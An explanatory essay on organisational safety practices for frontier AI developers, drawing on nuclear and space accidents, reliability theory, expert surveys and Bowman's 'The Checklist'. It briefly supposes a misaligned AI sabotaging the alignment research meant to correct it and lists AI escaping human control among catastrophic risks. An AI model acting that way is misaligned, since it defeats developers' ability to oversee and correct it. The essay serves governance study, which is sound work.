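# Organisational safety practices and checklists for frontier AI developers

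## What are organisational safety practices, and why might an AI company need them?

Organisational safety practices are the roles, procedures, reviews and habits by which a company tries to reduce the risk from what it builds. Examples include a rule that two people must sign off a dangerous test and a custom that any engineer in the room may stop it. Airlines and nuclear plants have used such practices for decades, and many people now want frontier AI developers to do the same. These are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

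Much of the demand for these practices comes from people worried about existential risks, which could permanently destroy or curtail humanity's long-term potential. The obvious example is extinction, perhaps through an engineered pandemic. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes permanent dystopia, since humanity could not recover from it. The paper traces catastrophic risk from AI to four sources: malicious use, races between companies or states, systems that escape human control, and accidents caused by the complexity of AI and of the organisations developing it. Organisational practices are relevant to all four, but most directly to accidents.

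A safety checklist is a fixed list of questions people must answer or actions they must take, with evidence, before or during risky work. For example, a developer's staff might have to confirm that outsiders have tried to get a new model to help with a cyberattack, and attach the outsiders' report as proof. An audit is an examination of work by people who did not do it. Internal auditors are employees who test the company's risk controls and report to its board, not to the managers they examine. In an outside audit, an independent body examines the company using non-public information, such as unpublished test results. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Such rules might bar the company from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until certain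 safeguards work.

### Two accidents and the organisations around them

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents. A valve sticks for physical reasons, but one person chose the valve, another decided how often to inspect it, and a third may or may not have heard that it had stuck before. Two American disasters illustrate the role of organisational factors.

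On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know they were losing coolant. They had no gauge for the water level over the core and inferred from a different instrument that there was plenty, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core partly melted. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

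The valve's indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of the manufacturer's senior engineers had warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on the warning. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which the US Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, found that the regulator, the NRC, had also known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had thought most of them unimportant.

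NASA had written warnings about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart about 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing everyone on board, because hot gas escaped through a booster-rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warnings back to 1977, when a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the joint's design unchanged was "unacceptable". Memos in 1978 and 1979 repeated the objection, and the commission found no reply to them. In November 1981 inspectors found the first O-ring damage from a flight. As more damage turned up, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

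By July 1985, NASA was worried enough about the joint to place a formal constraint on launches. The manager of the booster project waived it six times in a row. On the eve of the flight, with temperatures forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees. Thiokol's management reversed the advice, and a NASA manager decided not to report the dispute to more senior officials. The top officials responsible for the launch did not know about the waivers or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known.

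This case counts against relying on procedure, because NASA had a procedure and followed it. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and three further levels of management reviewed the certifications. The reviews produced several inches of paperwork, which did not mention the O-ring problem.

Researchers use the term "safety culture" for the shared attitudes and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat danger and bad news. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in a strong safety culture, staff see safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it, leaders support them, and people can raise problems without fear of retribution. As an example of a weak one, they cite Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros.

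They also use Challenger to argue that catastrophes can happen without competition, since the space race had largely ended by 1986. This is only half convincing, because they also describe a launch culture bent on keeping up the pace, and the commission's history shows that Thiokol won the contract because of its low cost. An organisation can evidently put itself under pressure without a rival. Their other example is stronger. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and the state-run facility had no significant competition.

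### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of valves in the emergency water lines, so the operators could not see that a critical valve was closed. A designer would probably not have thought to list a paper tag among the reactor's hazards.

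Perrow was just as pessimistic about the usual remedy of adding backups. He argued that backups add parts, which create new interactions, and that they encourage people to take more risk. Challenger's joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of the first ring caused the second to fail, and that managers had believed a cold launch would be survivable partly because they trusted the backup.

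A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began from the opposite observation: some organisations run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the work in the mid-1980s and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called such bodies high-reliability organisations. In 1999 Weick and two co-authors boiled the findings down to five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains for an audience of AI researchers:

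1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff report every mistake and study near misses, and they take a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People with different training offer rival explanations of the same odd event, and colleagues frequently attack one another's conclusions in formal reviews.
3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always keeps the current state of the whole system in view and asks whether the known inputs account for what it is doing.
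4. Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises, including the quick assembly of an improvised team for a problem nobody has met before.
5. Deference to expertise, which Dietterich lists as "under-specification of structures". Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly travels through the whole organisation instead of up one reporting line.

The fifth habit is the one that Thiokol's engineers most obviously lacked on the night before the launch.

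The two schools disagree about whether an organisation can have central control and local freedom at once. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), Perrow's followers think it can't, because centralising decisions makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, and decentralising them does the reverse. The Berkeley school thinks an organisation can have both if it centralises its goals and culture and leaves decisions to people on the spot.

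The evidence has not settled the matter. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses with nuclear weapons, which can be read as proof of either luck or good defences. Leveson and colleagues think that both camps defined their terms too loosely for their claims to be tested. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most accident-prone class, yet no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident and airliners seldom crash. Refineries and chemical plants, which he placed in a safer class, have high accident rates. The systems the Berkeley group admired were not tightly coupled. Engineers had divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The aircraft carriers, which the group observed in peacetime, could delay or divert a plane.

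This last objection is probably the most useful point in the debate for an AI company. If slack in the design accounted for much of the safety, then a developer that copies the habits, which are easier to adopt, but leaves no time between finishing a model and releasing it would miss much of the benefit.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools through the idea of practical drift. People depart from written procedure a little at a time because the shortcut is quicker and nothing bad happens, and a good record makes them complacent. Six waivers in a row look a lot like drift. On this account, the Berkeley theory describes an organisation while it keeps its safety habits, and Perrow's describes it after years of drift, when an emergency suddenly demands close coordination that the staff can no longer manage. If this is right, a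 long run without accidents is weak evidence that people still follow the practices behind it.

### Layers with holes

In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organisation puts several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they line up. Some holes are errors by front-line staff, while others are older and come from managers' decisions or flawed design.

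The appeal of the model is arithmetic. Suppose a developer has three layers: tests before release, a committee that reviews the release, and monitoring of the model in use. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous faults. If the layers fail independently, then of 1,000 such faults 100 get past the tests, 10 of those get past the committee, and 1 gets past the monitoring:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

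Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if a fault that one layer misses is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next. Otherwise, the second number has to be the committee's miss rate among faults the tests missed, and the third has to be the monitors' miss rate among faults that both the tests and the committee missed. If those two rates rise to 50%, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high as before. If all three layers miss exactly the same faults, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing, nor would a fourth layer that missed those faults too.

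Layers inside one company tend towards the bad end of this range because they often share deadlines, managers and information. A single launch date can cut the time available to the testers, the committee that has to read their results, and the engineers setting up the monitoring, all in the same fortnight. If all of them answer to the executive who wants the release, that person's idea of an acceptable problem becomes the standard in every layer. Each of NASA's four levels of review relied largely on what the level below had certified, so an omission near the bottom passed through the rest. This is why proposals for AI companies emphasise reviewers with their own reporting lines.

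### What is different about AI

Reactor designers work from well-established physics and test their components to extremes, yet they still have accidents. AI developers have no comparable theory. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that even the people who build these systems do not understand their inner workings, and conclude that developers should focus more on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes than on eliminating every accident. They describe a small accident at OpenAI, in which researchers tidying up code flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model, so training rewarded what it should have discouraged. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped the run.

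New abilities can also appear during training without anyone predicting them, so a checklist written beforehand may not cover them. Flaws can go unnoticed too. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, turned out to have a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Leveson and colleagues count stable technical processes among the hallmarks of high-reliability organisations, which made the task easier for those organisations. An aircraft carrier's crew practises for years on much the same ship, while a frontier developer's staff face a different system after every major training run.

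Finally, a model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. The damaged core at Three Mile Island stayed inside its building, but a developer has no practical way to recall copies of a model once they are in circulation. Criminals and foreign states have reason to steal these files. Theft also undermines the Swiss cheese arithmetic, because a thief will look for a path through the holes rather than wait for them to line up by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to combine the habits of high-reliability organisations with the "security mindset" of computer-security professionals, who study a system by working out how they would make it fail on purpose.

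## What do existential-risk analyses recommend to AI developers?

A developer applying all this still has to decide which dangers to tackle first and how much safety is enough. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) borrows tools for those decisions from engineers who study hazards in other industries. A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made ten recommendations for AI companies.

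### Risk without recovery

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the hazard term covers both how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how badly that contact harms them. The owner of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from any town (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Similarly, an AI developer worried about engineered pandemics could leave detailed virology out of a model's training data, give access only to vetted laboratories, or pay for better detection of outbreaks.

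Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign in this formula only to show that the factors interact. There are no units for multiplying the severity of a pathogen by the vulnerability of a city. The formula is still a useful reminder that a developer can work on any of the three factors, and that protective measures achieve little where there is little hazard, as with protective clothing at a plant that handles only water.

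An extended version divides the result by "ability to cope", the capacity to recover from an accident. Most companies have some ability to recover. For example, a developer whose chatbot insults customers can withdraw it, apologise and release a better one. But an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so the ability to cope with it is zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is limitless.

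Dividing by zero here is best read as meaning that developers can't make this class of accident less likely by trial and error, which is how most industries became safe. Any work on hazard, exposure and vulnerability has to come before an accident. Taken literally, the formula can't help a company set priorities, because it makes the risk infinite whether the hazard is one in a billion or one in ten, and halving the exposure to either leaves the risk infinite.

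To compare levels of safety, they use "nines of reliability". If a process succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Suppose a developer's release process has a 99% chance of keeping any one model from causing a disaster. Then 1 − p is 0.01 and k, the number of nines, is 2. If the developer releases 50 models and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none causes a disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With one more nine (99.9%), it is about 95%.

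Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that when a failure can happen only once, nobody should stop improving reliability at a generally accepted level, as many industries do. If existential catastrophes strike at random at a steady average rate, each extra nine of reliability makes them ten times rarer and so makes civilisation's expected lifetime ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore lengthens it by the same factor as going from 90% to 99%, even though the gain is less than one percentage point.

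The measure depends on p, which nobody knows. A developer would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than one release in 1,000 ends in disaster, and its models and methods would change many times over that many releases. Nines are useful for explaining why "it has worked so far" is a poor argument, but a company can't use them to determine how safe it is.

### Conditions inside the company

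Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the habit of looking for the single root cause of an accident. Complex systems fail through feedback loops and many small contributions, so they think it more fruitful to ask how each factor contributed. Several of the factors they name belong to the organisation:

- the safety team's resources, including whether there is a team at all, how many people it has, and how much computing power and money for data it gets
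- incentives, such as whether anyone earns a reward for work that makes a model safer without making it more capable
- the judgement of leaders, which they call "leadership epistemics" and which covers awareness, prudence and the quality of the organisation's collective thinking
- pressure to be productive and to beat competitors, which leads teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs.

Existential-risk analyses also consider the price of safety features, because designers are more likely to include cheap ones. They rank safety culture above all these factors, quoting a view that it is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents.

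This list is hard to disagree with but also hard to act on. A board can quickly double the safety team's budget, but it has no comparable way to ensure that leaders are wise. The paper was written for researchers, and its practical product is a questionnaire for them called the x-risk sheet. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues later gave advice for companies.

### Ten recommendations

The organisational chapter of the overview ends with ten recommendations and cites practice in other industries for several of them. It reports no trial of any of them inside an AI company, so the support comes from argument, analogy and cases where something went wrong.

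The most demanding recommendation comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence that their plans are safe before they start training a model. The evidence would include grounded predictions of the model's abilities, plans for monitoring, release and information security, and a demonstration that the company makes decisions soundly. This is meant to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a company doesn't go ahead merely because nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. They compare this to Russian roulette, which people can refuse to play without proof that the gun is loaded.

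The same chapter stresses that new abilities appear during training without warning. If so, developers will struggle to make grounded predictions, a problem the chapter does not resolve. One possible answer is that a company shouldn't build a system whose abilities it can't predict, but this would turn a request for documentation into something close to a ban. Developers have applied a weaker version of this principle when releasing models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

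Once a model exists, they recommend that outsiders attack it. A red team tries to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses, and an external one can find mistakes that the builders miss or have reasons not to look for. Of the ten recommendations, this one probably has the most direct evidence. For instance, a deliberate attack exposed KataGo's hidden weakness. But a red team that finds nothing hasn't proved that the system has no faults, since it may have been unlucky or short of time. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call outside red teaming inadequate on its own, since the company is better placed to find some problems.

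Staged release means giving a model to a few users, fixing what goes wrong and then widening access. It limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The paper also suggests that a company hold back its next, more powerful model until the current one has proved safe over time. It cites products whose dangers took years to emerge, including leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide, as well as Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went undetected for years in software used across the internet. These examples show how slowly some harms come to light, but they are less helpful to a company planning a staged release over six weeks, since none of those dangers would have shown up in that time.

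Under publication review, an internal board would read a company's research papers before publication and assess whether someone could misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful models, and prefer that people use these models through the company's own systems. They also describe how researchers changed a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The case shows that a small change can turn harmless research into harmful research, but it isn't evidence that a review board would notice the danger.

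Response plans reduce delay and confusion by assigning roles and setting out steps for emergencies such as a cyberattack or a model behaving destructively. A named person with authority to halt the run would have helped in an event like OpenAI's sign-flip accident. The paper's argument for such plans is that high-reliability organisations have them. In the risk equation, a plan increases the ability to cope, so it is most useful for accidents small enough to survive.

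Two recommendations concern who makes decisions about risk. The first is to appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for managing risk, and to set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. The second is to have that officer review every decision to train a model or expand its use, so that the choice does not depend on the chief executive's whims, while making clear who bears final responsibility. Both are meant to prevent a situation in which everyone is concerned about risk but no one is responsible for managing it. One argument for the role is that chief risk officers are common in finance and medicine. The analogy is reasonable, but a bank's risk officer can draw on decades of data about loan defaults, while an AI company's has no comparable record of catastrophes.

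A short story in the same chapter provides the best argument that these two measures are insufficient. A fictional company has hired a chief risk officer only to satisfy a regulator. The officer warns that the safeguards against misuse are too weak for the next model, finds no support among the other executives and reluctantly signs off. A hacker then uses the model in a failed attack on a bank. When the officer asks for a delay before the following model, the chief executive replies that everything turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, bound to silence by a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The company had both a risk officer and a review, but the officer had no power to block the decision, and the recommendations do not say what should happen when the risk officer and the chief executive disagree.

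The recommendation on safe design borrows five principles from engineering: several layers of defence, backups for any part whose failure would be fatal, loose connections between parts so that failures spread slowly, duties divided so that no single person has undue influence, and designs that fail in the least harmful way. They are meant to prevent one fault or one person from causing a catastrophe. The principles have a long record in other industries, but this is the most general of the ten recommendations, and Perrow's objection that backups add complexity applies to AI systems as much as to nuclear reactors.

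On information security, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection in proportion to the value and danger of what could be stolen, since a thief who has the model can ignore every safeguard the company controls. Eventually this may mean matching or exceeding the security of the best government agencies. In the meantime they suggest outside security audits, careful screening of recruits and cooperation with government. This advice is in tension with some of the other recommendations, because each outside red team with deep access to a model is another possible route for a thief.

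The final recommendation is that a company devote a substantial part of its staff and budget to safety research: "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists". The aim is to keep the company's ability to build powerful models from outrunning its ability to control them. As evidence of an imbalance, the paper cites fifty publications on general capabilities for every one on safety, which puts safety at about 2% of the total. But this ratio describes publications across a whole field, while the recommendation is about people in a company, and the argument doesn't show why the share should be 30% rather than 15% or 60%. The word "say" suggests that the figure is meant as a rough one, and the paper adds that the share may need to rise as models become more dangerous.

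A headcount is also easy to game. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", their term for exaggerating a commitment to safety or presenting capabilities work as safety work. For example, training a model on users' preferences makes it less likely to produce abusive language, but also makes it more capable, because users prefer clever assistants. A company could reach 30% by counting everyone who works on such training, without hiring anyone or changing anyone's work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that research should improve safety relative to capabilities, and that companies should measure both instead of trusting their intuition. This test is better than the percentage but much harder to apply.

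### What experts said when asked

Without trials, the next best thing may be to ask many experts instead of three. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) did this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked about "AGI labs", companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. These labs included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

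In April and May 2023, 92 experts were invited to take a survey on what AI developers should do, and 51 answered. The survey had 50 statements, of which 30 were compulsory, and respondents scored each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On average, 85.2% of survey respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% agreement: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, outside red teams, safety restrictions on use, monitoring of released models, and internal review of research before publication. The table pairs the ten recommendations with the closest statements in the survey.

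| Recommendation | Closest survey statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative evidence of safety before training | Assess risks before training powerful models | 1.6 |
| Outside red teams | Commission external red teams before release | 1.8 |
| Staged release | Release powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Publication review | Review research for potential harms before publishing | 1.7 |
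| Response plans | Plan for security incidents; practise an emergency response | 1.7; 1.6 |
| Chief risk officer and internal audit | Appoint a chief risk officer; have an internal audit team | 1.4; 1.3 |
| Reviewed decisions | Have at least two people make critical decisions | 1.4 |
| Safe design principles | No close match | – |
| Strong information security | Eventually match or exceed intelligence agencies | 1.4 |
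| At least 30% of research scientists on safety | Have a significant fraction of employees work on safety | 1.7 |

Practices for finding faults in a model mostly scored higher than practices that redistribute authority within the company or slow a release. Familiarity may explain part of this difference. A quarter of respondents to the statement on "enterprise risk management", a company-wide system for handling risk, said they didn't know, and Schuett and colleagues think many had never come across the frameworks it mentioned.

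The pairing also shows how much the agreement depends on loose wording. A company could assess the risks of a training run, find them alarming and train anyway, and it would still have done what the survey's statement asks. The demand for affirmative evidence would rule this out. Likewise, a score of 1.7 for a "significant fraction" of staff does not show support for 30%. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract phrasing raised agreement, but they consider this an advantage because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. That is fair up to a point, but the median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or less than 25 seconds per statement, and experts who agree on a principle that quickly may well disagree about a specific threshold and date.

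Respondents disagreed more about practices that involved rival companies or limited progress. Only one of the 50 statements failed to win a majority: that companies should notify one another before releasing powerful models. About 42% agreed with it, and its average score of 0.4 was the lowest in the survey. Letting researchers from other companies scrutinise a model before release scored 0.7. A rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6 and drew the most opposition, though only 16.2% opposed it.

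Schuett and colleagues did not ask survey respondents to give reasons. At a workshop they held while the survey was open, participants mentioned several obstacles relevant to these items. For example, competition law may forbid some cooperation between companies, and a company may give up profit for safety only if its rivals do the same.

The survey used a purposive sample, in which the researchers picked people they considered expert instead of drawing names at random from a defined population. This limits how far the numbers generalise. The researchers concede that they probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who didn't. They also looked mainly for a record in AGI safety and governance, and suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation or nuclear power, who could have said whether the borrowed practices work in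 the industries they came from.

Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs. Thirty-three people agreed to be named, and 11 of those were at Google DeepMind. Lab employees supported the practices more strongly than any other group, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Schuett and colleagues infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. Another explanation is that employees who are invited to a safety survey and accept tend to work on safety already. Their answers are good evidence that developers employ people who want these practices, but not that chief executives will approve them.

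The evidence for the gap is also weaker than it looks. The gap is statistically significant only when the researchers pool all the ratings on all the statements, which overstates the evidence because one person's ratings tend to rise and fall together. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement, though lab staff gave lower ratings than others to two of the more demanding ideas. Their average rating for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 from other respondents. For telling a government before releasing a powerful model, it was 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics.

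In a later survey, from 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether particular measures would be effective against systemic risks (society-wide harms) and whether they were technically feasible. At least 91% considered every measure feasible. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as most effective, with 70–91% agreement depending on the type of risk. Agreement was 70–86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62–87% for pre-release outside audits.

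It is more useful to ask whether a measure would work than whether companies should adopt it, but the answers are still forecasts. For incident reporting, we can compare the forecasts with some evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction. Reports don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them, as NASA's memos about the O-rings showed. Outside audits did well in both surveys, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that no mechanism yet exists to confirm that companies' safety claims are accurate.

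*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise, assessed risks rather than practices. It was a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings over several rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would, within five years, lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as they were. In the list of the most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%.

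They then repeated the exercise for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". Five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Even so, the panel did not expect realistic precautions to make the danger small. It held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators most responsible for dealing with the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a compatible judgement, calling current techniques for managing risk "improving but insufficient".

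Some of the same advice now appears outside Western safety research. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had contributors from Chinese companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, though it does not represent the companies' official positions. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming before release, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over a system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

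These sources may not independently confirm one another, because the field is small and its members read each other's work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, answered the GovAI survey, co-wrote the Delphi study and co-led the programme behind the Chinese report. Others also appear on more than one of the lists. Still, their agreement shows that a developer that rejects outside testing is rejecting mainstream expert advice.

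### A developer's own list

The recommendations so far apply to any frontier AI developer at any time. Sam Bowman's "The Checklist" (2024) instead sets out what a company in Anthropic's position would have to achieve at each stage of AI progress. It consists mostly of goals, with few actions that a developer could check off. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, presented it as a personal view and said that most people at the company would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

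Bowman divides it into three chapters by how capable the company's best models are. In the first, "Preparation", models cannot yet replace human workers in all kinds of work. The second begins with what Bowman calls transformative AI, which could do any remote job, including AI research. In the third, models are broadly superhuman.

Most of the goals belong to the first chapter, and many overlap with the ten recommendations. The company should improve its defences against theft, build tests for dangerous capabilities before it needs them, and prepare to pause development or withdraw a model without going bankrupt. Internal teams should challenge the claims of the people who build the safeguards, and the board should approve high-stakes releases. Bowman also proposes a test for a company's safety rules, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for dismissing fears about AGI. If another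 developer adopted the rules and put such a sceptic in charge of them, good rules would still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to everyone. This test is more probing than most of the survey's 50 statements because it assumes that the person applying the rules doesn't believe in them.

Bowman wrote that, subject to safety constraints, staying close to the frontier of AI capabilities is perhaps the company's top priority in the first stage, since safety researchers need the most advanced models to work on. None of the ten recommendations matches this goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika would class it as competition pressure, one of the factors that lead teams to cut corners. Both views can be right, because access to strong models helps safety research, but a company that believes its own survival is necessary for safety can use that belief to reject any precaution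 that threatens its position.

The second chapter is shorter, and its goals are far harder. By this stage the company must be able to defend its models against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. Before the stage ends, it must also fully solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, or a related problem almost as difficult. Bowman expected human-level AI researchers to do much of that work. The third chapter contains no goals. If the company has not succeeded by then, it will probably be too late, and Bowman hoped that institutions with democratic legitimacy would make the remaining decisions.

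Critics focused on this imbalance. One compared the plan to the joke about a business plan whose middle step is a row of question marks and whose last step is profit, and found little in the second chapter beyond an instruction to do the safety work properly. Another pointed out that Bowman listed no concrete lines of research that might plausibly solve alignment completely, and proposed instead that developers stop at AI roughly as able as the best human experts, make it trustworthy, and delay anything much smarter for years. The same critic thought the security timetable too slow, because Bowman's standard for early transformative AI would stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and a state capable of those attacks would make its best effort to steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

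Some of this criticism is unfair, because the document was meant to list goals. Nobody in 2024 could have written detailed instructions for aligning superhuman systems, and Bowman said that Anthropic did not expect to specify in advance which tests would prove a near-human-level model safe. Instead, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given use. The remaining objection is that if Anthropic needs AI systems to solve alignment, it has to trust them with the work before it has the solution, and a misaligned system could sabotage the research meant to correct it.

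A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog addresses this danger. It argues that developers would ideally understand alignment thoroughly before they have to depend on such models, but that researchers are unlikely to succeed well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they have. If that is right, being ready to pause may be the most important goal in Bowman's first chapter.

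## How is an AI safety checklist designed?

The designer of a safety checklist must decide what would count as meeting a goal such as being ready to pause, who answers the questions, and what happens after a bad answer, among other things. Few people have done this for existential risk. When GovAI reviewed methods that AI companies could borrow from other dangerous industries, in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), it knew of only a few checklists suited to catastrophic risks from AI, including the x-risk sheet.

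### The x-risk sheet

The sheet is for assessing research papers rather than companies, so none of its questions cover who may stop a release or whether the board hears bad news. It is still a good place to start because Hendrycks and Mazeika explained their reason for every question and published five completed examples.

Questions 1 to 8 cover the work's long-term impact, 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and general capabilities, and 15 is for other remarks. Researchers answer seven questions in writing and eight with a checkbox.

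| | Question, in short | Answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the work reduce existential risk? | Written | Makes authors state a case and anticipate objections |
| 2 | Which hazards or failures does it affect directly? | Written | Basic risk analysis looks at direct causes |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Written | Safety culture, audits and deadlines also influence accidents |
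| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | Written | Separates preventing a catastrophe from doing some other good |
| 5 | Are the results fragile, for example because nobody has shown them on leading-edge models? | Box | Fragile results are less likely to affect how people build AI |
| 6 | Is it implausible that any system could ever do the task much better than people? | Box | A future human-level AI might make the work redundant |
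| 7 | Does the approach depend strongly on human experts or human reliability? | Box | People are unreliable |
| 8 | Does it cost a lot of capability or economic value? | Box | Competing companies may not adopt it unless the law requires it |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Written | More capable AI can be safer or more dangerous |
| 10 | How could it speed up capabilities or existential risks? | Written | Makes authors argue against their own work |
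| 11 | Does it advance tasks that usually count as capabilities research? | Box | Suggests a side effect on capabilities |
| 12 | Does it help research towards general goals such as efficiency, reasoning or planning? | Box | Suggests a side effect on capabilities |
| 13 | In people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill? | Box | Suggests that the skill comes with general intelligence |
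| 14 | Does it improve safety by way of, or along with, other capabilities? | Box | Suggests a relatively large side effect |
| 15 | What else needs clarifying? | Written | Lets authors explain their answers |

A tick in any of the eight boxes is a warning sign. Under the instructions, researchers leave a box empty if the question does not apply, so an empty box can mean "no", "not applicable" or "we didn't think about it". Question 12 has a single box for 19 goals, so a tick doesn't show which of them the work advances.

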